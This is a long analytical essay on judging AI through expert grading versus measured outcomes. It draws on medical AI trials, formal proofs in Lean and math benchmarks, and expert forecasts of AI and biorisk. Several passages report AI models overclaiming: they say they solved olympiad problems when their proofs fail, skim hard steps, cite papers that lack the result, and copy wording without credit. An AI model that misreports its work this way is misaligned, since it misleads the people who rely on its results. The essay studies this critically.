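All this gives researchers a reason to count the errors that experts find instead of waiting for health outcomes. If a clinician prescribes a pregnant patient a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, we can call it a mistake before anyone is harmed. Medicine already has good evidence about what works for many conditions, so a tool that gets more patients the right treatment should improve their health even if no trial of the tool is large enough to show it.

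Patients' reports can also be a worse guide than expert grading. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and been satisfied when they got it. A clinic that judged its staff by how many patients went elsewhere would encourage bad prescribing.

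But the argument depends on the graders finding real errors, and the grading at Penda was not very reliable. When two physicians graded the same visit, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) on whether it contained a treatment error was only 0.22. Random disagreement makes a real improvement harder to see, so it doesn't explain why the panel found fewer errors with AI.

A bias in favor of AI-assisted notes would be more serious. The graders never met the patients, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write it down could look careless, so the AI might improve the note without improving the care. Two AI models that graded the same kind of notes found larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 21.5%) than the physicians did (13%).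 Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason, since an AI model had already checked those notes during the visit.

### Doctors who met the patients disagree

A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested whether doctors who read notes reach the same conclusions as doctors who have seen the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using the original or final plan. Afterwards, the physician compared the two plans without being told which was which.

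After 95% of visits, the health workers said the tool had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But among the 450 patients in the properly blinded comparison, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Missing medications became slightly less common, but unhelpful tests became more common.

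For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had not met them also graded the plans from the written records. The two groups of doctors came to different conclusions about the same care:

| Effect of the AI's comments, 59 patients | Academic physicians, from records | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 16 points lower | 4 points lower, not significant |
| How often they chose this plan as the less harmful one | 25 points more often than the original | 7 points less often, not significant |

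If the researchers had asked only the academic physicians, they would have reported a clear success. But the 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers had picked cases in which the treating physicians saw serious harm or a large change between the plans. With so few patients, the gap between 16 and 4 points could also be partly due to chance. The gap in the second row is harder to explain by chance.

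The doctors who saw the patients weren't necessarily right. Much of the disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure, which the AI often told health workers to treat. The academic physicians had more training and may have better appreciated the long-term risk, but the doctors who saw the patients may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take the pills. Someone would have to follow the patients for years to find out who was right.

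Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After the AI's comments, health workers ordered 27 more anemia tests, and only one was positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anemia had it, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three. The comments also led health workers to drop 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive. Overall, the AI didn't significantly improve how often patients with these conditions would have received the right treatment.

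Graded errors are therefore a better substitute for health outcomes when the grader knows something that isn't in the note. At Penda, physicians could have re-examined a random sample of patients after their visits, or the clinics could have run laboratory tests on them. Either would have needed far fewer patients than a trial that measured deaths.

### Cancers found and cancers missed in Sweden

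Breast screening has an advantage over primary care because later diagnoses show which cancers the doctors missed. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden's screening program to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the software also helped the radiologists make decisions.

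In an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The difference was not quite statistically significant. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes a later analysis in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

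If 12 of every 100 mammograms get a second reader, radiologists do 112 readings instead of 200, which is 44% fewer. This saving in work is a measured benefit even if the AI finds no extra cancers, as long as it doesn't cause radiologists to miss any.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and treating them exposes women to unnecessary surgery or drugs. Most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The expert panel took this as a sign of real benefit, which is a reasonable inference from the type of cancer.

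Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, provide a more direct check. Many are cancers that radiologists missed, so there should be fewer of them if AI finds dangerous cancers earlier. The MASAI trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it tested whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening by more than a margin chosen in advance. That may be enough for a health service short of radiologists, which can save nearly half of the reading work without finding fewer cancers, but a service that wants to prevent more deaths would need stronger evidence. Interval cancers are a much more direct measure of patients' health than a radiologist's opinion of the software, but women can live for many years with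 breast cancer, so learning whether AI-supported screening reduces deaths will take far longer.

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, a program that has since been updated. In Norwegian screening records, version 2.1 was better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found at screening, giving the highest risk score to 93.5% of them, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. It was no better at flagging interval cancers, which appear between screenings, giving the highest score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7. A clinic that upgrades would need to keep counting its interval cancers to learn whether the new version helps its patients.

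## What does judgment add when a proof can be checked? Evidence from mathematics

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof within days, while a hospital may wait years to learn whether its software helped patients. If measured outcomes can replace expert judgment in any field, they should be able to do so in mathematics. AI has now proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, which settles whether it can prove hard theorems. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a checked theorem is the one people meant, whether it is new and important, and whether anyone understands it.

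### What a check in Lean settles

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

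A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and this became a practical concern in 2026, when AI models became good at finding such bugs. De Moura (2026) describes the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean now comes with several alternative kernels, so users can check a proof with all of them. Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote a formal proof that one of these kernels, con-leche, is consistent. Breitner, who supervised that work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to.

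So a proof that passes several kernels establishes, about as firmly as anything can, that the stated theorem follows from the axioms. But a person has to make sure that the statement says what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

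In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. If a, b and c are all zero, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful, but nobody could prove it, so someone would notice the mistake.

A mistake in stating a theorem is more dangerous when it makes the theorem too easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Suppose someone stating it in Lean writes "differ by at most two" and forgets to require that the primes in a pair be different. Pairs such as (7, 7) then count, so the statement follows from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though it establishes nothing about twin primes.

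A Lean file may also prove less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted each Lean file as a checked paper would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

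### Checking that the statement is right

AI systems often get the statement wrong when they translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 178 theorems, from postgraduate to research level. The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8, wrote code that Lean accepted in 61.8% of attempts, but only 11.2% of all attempts proved the intended theorem.

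Han and colleagues measured this with "shadows", smaller theorems that together are equivalent to the intended one. For example, if the intended theorem is that every object of some kind has properties P and Q, one shadow is that every such object has P, and another is that every such object has Q. Lean then checks whether the AI's theorem implies both shadows, and whether the shadows together imply the AI's theorem. A theorem that covers only P fails the first check, and one that adds an unwanted claim fails the second. The results matched expert judgments 98.8% of the time. Experts have to approve a set of shadows only once, and a program can then apply their judgment to any number of attempts.

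This works when somebody has already written a correct version of the theorem in Lean. For new results, people may have to read a great deal of code. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Xena says that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and that Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof exists, because a wrong definition would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove. That reasoning wouldn't catch a mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one, like the one about twin primes.

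### Tao's remark about FrontierMath

Until recently, most tests of AI in mathematics required only a final answer. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a program can grade it. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, looked at some of the hardest problems and said they would "resist AIs for several years at least."

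When FrontierMath launched, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. A month later, OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, though OpenAI had used a more powerful setup and the two tests may have covered different problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note in *First Proof*, has access to some of its problems and solutions.

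Scores still kept rising. OpenAI reported a score of 40% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The next month, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of a new tier of 48 problems that Epoch AI had designed to be harder than the originals.

Tao gave no date or score, so his remark is hard to call simply right or wrong. The best models still couldn't solve most of the hardest problems 14 months later, but he clearly expected slower progress than there was. One possible reason is that a mathematician judges a problem by how hard it is to solve properly, while FrontierMath gives full credit for a correct answer however the model reached it.

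Other experts were surprised too. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, leads a group that studies how people find proofs in order to make computers find them. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers says the group always knew that language models might succeed without insights from this kind of study, but was surprised by how quickly they did. Introducing Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Buzzard says he probably wouldn't have believed in 2024 what mathematicians would be doing with AI in 2026.

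*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes the current version of FrontierMath, which has four tiers of problems with known answers and a separate collection of unsolved research problems. The tiers can still be useful for comparing models, but they can't set an upper limit on what AI can do, because AI has since proved conjectures that no human had been able to prove. A solution to one of the unsolved problems would be better evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

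### Right answers with bad proofs

Grading only final answers can also make a model look better than it is. A model can work out the first few cases, spot a pattern and assume that it continues, when it may not. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Competition answers usually do follow the pattern, so a test that grades only answers rarely penalizes this guessing.

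In March 2025, for *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, soon after the problems came out. Experts graded the proofs as they would a student's, for a total of up to 42 points. Several of the models did very well on competitions that ask only for a number, but the best of the six models in the first version of the paper averaged about 2 points, or just under 5%. Some models generalized from small cases without giving a proof. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, and AI models that graded the proofs gave far higher marks than the experts did.

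The paper's low scores were out of date within days, when a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 24% on the same problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Many forecasters had expected this to take longer. The olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired former medalists to mark its own.

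Experts graded the proofs both times, so the rise from 5% to 83% wasn't due to a switch to automatic scoring. The graders were probably right about both sets of models, but the March marks, like AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, were a poor guide to newer systems. The companies' models weren't public. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model that Petrov's group tested on the July problems, scored about 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

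### Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted his post. GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

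Lean couldn't have prevented this mistake. The solutions were presumably correct, and formal versions would have passed every check, since Lean doesn't record who proved something first. Only someone who knew the literature, or knew how Bloom kept his list, could tell that the results weren't new. Bloom himself hadn't known about the papers, and GPT-5 had searched the literature better than he had. That ability is useful, though it isn't the one OpenAI advertised.

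The expert's correction also did not indicate what AI would do next. By January 2026, people working with AI had produced proofs of Erdős problems that really had been open and had formalized those proofs in Lean, according to a timeline from Lean FRO, which develops Lean.

### How First Proof tests research mathematics

The Erdős episode shows why a test of research ability needs problems with no published solution. It also helps if somebody knows the answer, so that experts can grade the attempts. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, meets both needs by asking researchers for questions from their own work that they have solved but not yet published.

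Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first batch, which had ten questions, in February 2026. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while people tried AI systems on the questions, and they called this an informal experiment. Nobody formally graded the attempts or verified that the AI had worked without human help.

The second batch was much stricter. The organizers ran every system themselves and gave each one 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, whose known proofs were at most eight pages long (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty experts then refereed the solutions, with two or three judging each one. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, which kept referees from favoring a particular company. But a referee who distrusted AI could still have marked down every solution,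 since they all came from AI.

The editors counted a solution as a pass if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could make them without anyone needing to check the correction. Together, the four systems passed on seven of the ten problems, but no single system passed on all seven. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system of that name, which academics built on public models, passed on six. GPT-5.5 Pro, given one query per problem at about $12 each, solved four of the nine problems in the paper's comparison.

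These scores don't measure what share of research questions AI could answer at the time. The organizers first tried the candidate problems on several public models, and none solved any of the ten problems in the final set. This made the set harder than an ordinary sample of short research questions. The eight-page limit made the set easier by excluding the longer arguments that major results usually need.

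### What the referees noticed

The mathematicians who contributed problems also wrote down, before the test, how hard each had been. Their estimates were a poor guide to which problems AI would solve:

| Problem | Effort reported by the contributors | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Several days | ProofCouncil passed |
| 2, geometry of folded strips | Perhaps years, or fairly quick for someone who knew a related published proof | Three systems solved it by adapting that proof |
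| 4, metric geometry | About a third of two weeks' working time | No system made substantial progress |
| 5, random differential equations | Four to five weeks for a team | One system solved it by a new method |

The experts disagreed about difficulty. A referee thought that someone who knew certain recent papers well could have solved problem 1 in a few hours. Systems did best on problems that resembled existing results, so experts may predict what AI will solve more accurately from how close a problem is to the literature than from how long it took a person.

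The referees found that many solutions worked through routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. A missing step would have stopped a Lean proof from compiling, but it takes an expert to notice that an important step is missing from a proof written in ordinary language.

Several solutions to problem 2 also reused wording, terms and labels from the contributor's earlier paper without citing it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues say they would have flagged this as plagiarism if a person had done it. But they had told referees to rate a correct, comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations or writing. Their headline result therefore measures whether AI can prove things, while the referees' comments are better evidence of whether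 mathematicians would accept its proofs from a colleague.

Five systems took part in the third batch, whose results came out in October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five problems and scored zero for each. The scale ran from −1 to 1, so a bad solution could score lower than no solution. This is sensible in mathematics because a specialist can waste a week on a proof that is plausible but wrong.

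Ten problems are too few to rank the leaders. If GPT-6 Astra's seven were all among ProofCouncil's nine, the two systems differed on only two problems. Even if they were equally good, one or the other would win both half the time. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is also uncertain evidence of progress, because the two batches had different problems.

First Proof counts failures as well as successes, which company announcements rarely do. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) goes further by testing models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

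### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros are easy to find, and Riemann hypothesized that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, if true, the hypothesis would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

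Wrong proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year, and specialists would normally need months or years to check a serious attempt. This proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

They could do this quickly because the statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and number theorists had vetted it, so nobody could have tailored the statement to fit the proof. The communities put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several kernels then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which prevented hidden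 malicious code from interfering with the check.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports another set of checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the nearly 1.5 million declarations used to prove them. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for a related family of functions.

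Expert judgment mattered here too, but most of it came before the proof existed. Specialists had already agreed on what the hypothesis means and written it in a form that a program could check any proof against, so no one's opinion of Claude could affect the result afterwards.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge posted a four-page note with the code, but no paper. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI models. The version from November 22 is 265 pages long and reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves everything the theorem needs, so two days after the release mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true, but this guide to why it was true still had large gaps. A much shorter Lean proof, of about 76,000 lines, followed on November 25. It should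 be easier to study, though Lean code isn't written to explain ideas.

A formal proof does not always add to what mathematicians know. In September 2026 Anthropic published 13 million lines of Lean in which Claude agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had accepted a human proof of the theorem since the 1990s. The formalization was strong evidence of what Claude could do, but unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it did not settle an open mathematical question.

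### What the Fields medalists object to

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with its results written in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made by building on a program that two other mathematicians had started.

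Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields medalists issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object to AI companies treating such problems as a benchmark. They argue that, for mathematicians, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

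The medalists' argument is partly about construct validity. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem almost always had to find new ideas first. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until graduate students could learn them from a textbook. A solved problem was therefore good evidence of better understanding. If an AI system can produce a correct solution that nobody has absorbed, a solved problem is much weaker evidence. The medalists also say that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They fear that a flood of correct statements could damage the process by which mathematicians pass on ideas and train students.

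Gowers gives the best reply to the declaration. He agrees with much of it, including that mathematics faces a crisis, but he rejects the idea that understanding is the one primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while for others it is the reverse. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds and everyone in between, and he doesn't want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their attitude is wrong.

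This is a strong reply to the claim about what mathematics is for, because 25 people can't settle that for everyone else, however distinguished they are. If someone wanted above all to know whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, Claude and Alpöge gave them what they wanted. It is a weaker reply to the worry about what mathematicians will stop learning, and Gowers's own example supports that worry. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and looked at the differences between successive cubes:

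1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

Each row lists the differences between neighbors in the row above. He noticed that cubes always end in a row of sixes, and that nth powers end in a row of n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He didn't prove the theorem, so his work would add nothing to a count of solved problems. But when he later studied the topic at school, he understood it much better because he had discovered part of it himself.

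Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and says that what counts as understanding has changed before. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but says universities have long rewarded people for publishing many papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing them. His point suggests that counting theorems was already a poor way to judge mathematicians, which is no defense of the benchmark.

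### Proving theorems and doing mathematics well

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that AI can prove hard theorems. The medalists accept it, as do some of Lean's leading experts, and checked proofs have settled the question for anyone who had doubted the experts or the companies. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", but warn that a hasty effort to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

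Checked proofs settle the question of AI capability only in a general form. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states that form as a template: some AI tools can do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some human supervision and some rate of success. Specifying each "some" requires separate evidence. The Riemann proof shows what Claude can do with a number theorist guiding it, but not what either could have done alone. First Proof controls the supervision and counts the failures, but only on problems with short proofs.

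Proving results is only part of doing mathematics well. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues divide research into choosing questions, developing theories to approach them, and proving the answers. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved only after William Thurston had found a new way to think about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to study how they change. Giving Perelman's task to an AI would not have tested whether it could make the other two contributions. First Proof measures only the last stage, and its organizers say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

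Understanding may be easier to test than they suggest for conjectures. Researchers could take a theorem with both an AI-written and a human-written explanation, randomly assign graduate students to read one, and then ask them all to prove a related result they hadn't seen. The students' success would be a measured outcome, and Lean could check their proofs. Experts would still have to choose the related result, since a poor choice would test only whether the students remembered what they had read.

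## Can experts tell what AI cannot yet do? Evidence from forecasts

When Terence Tao said that the hardest FrontierMath problems would resist AI for several years, he gave no date or score, so people can still argue about how wrong he was. Forecasting surveys avoid this problem by asking experts for a probability and a deadline, so anyone can later work out how far off the experts were and in which direction. In most of these surveys, experts underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. But in a study of whether AI helped beginners in a biology laboratory, most experts expected it to help more than it did.

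### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related trends. Some were specialists in a subject such as AI or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

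| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A low probability doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, since the same advances in AI raised all the scores. Both groups would have been surprised even if the four results always occurred together, which is the assumption most favorable to them. The chance of all four would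 then equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had found the same kind of error in contests he ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated scores the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped with this type of question.

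Across the 2022 tournament as a whole, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

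The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. By 2024, machines were capturing 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

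### Have forecasters caught up?

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

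A reader noted in a comment that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct solutions. The previous best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. With 15 problems, the standard error of a 33% score is about 12 percentage points, so ability may have improved less than the scores did. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question was about the score.

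In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. The experts had expected fast progress, but most of the increase they forecast for the year had happened by May.

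### A virology test that AI had already passed

Underestimating a score matters more when the score is meant to help people detect danger. The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack. Even specialists scored only 21.1% on the questions without images.

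In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a virology test.

The median respondent thought AI wouldn't match such a team until after 2030. When the researchers then made the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model already did, as of April 2025. The experts, most of whom had doctorates, were at least five years off on a question about their own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* notes that AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey. Part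 of their error may have come from misjudging what AI could already do, since they had no direct comparison to go by.

Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the experts should have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5% as soon as they heard about o3, but they might reasonably have kept it lower. Someone who thinks a feat is years away may assume that any AI capable of it will be far more advanced in other ways. When an AI with obvious weaknesses then manages it, they learn that the feat was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. But anyone can use this argument to explain away any warning, so it needs support from other evidence, such as a test of whether AI helps people do the work.

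The survey also asked experts to estimate the annual risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a live influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

### What happened in the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners with biology, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that people can do at a computer. Beginners with AI outperformed beginners who had only the internet, and even outperformed experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the nonprofit Active Site's randomized trial of physical laboratory work.

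The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off. Everyone worked independently for eight weeks on five tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

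The other results were more favorable to AI. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The researchers later added an analysis combining all five tasks, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't make beginners several times more successful, but it doesn't rule out a useful amount of help.

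During the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI users may have become more skeptical because they could see whether their attempts had worked, unlike the developers in METR's 2025 trial, who never learned how long a task would have taken without AI.

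More skilled users might have gained more from the models. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's authors, points out that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. But on the task where the researchers checked, people who used AI more or uploaded more images weren't significantly more likely to succeed.

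### Who predicted the trial best

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
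|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Every group of forecasters expected AI to help and overestimated how many people would succeed, with or without it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the error for the AI group. Four of its 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for the true success rate. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was above that range.

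The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. Parry and colleagues warn that the size of the gaps between the groups is uncertain because the groups were small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They consider the order more robust because it stayed the same in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasts.

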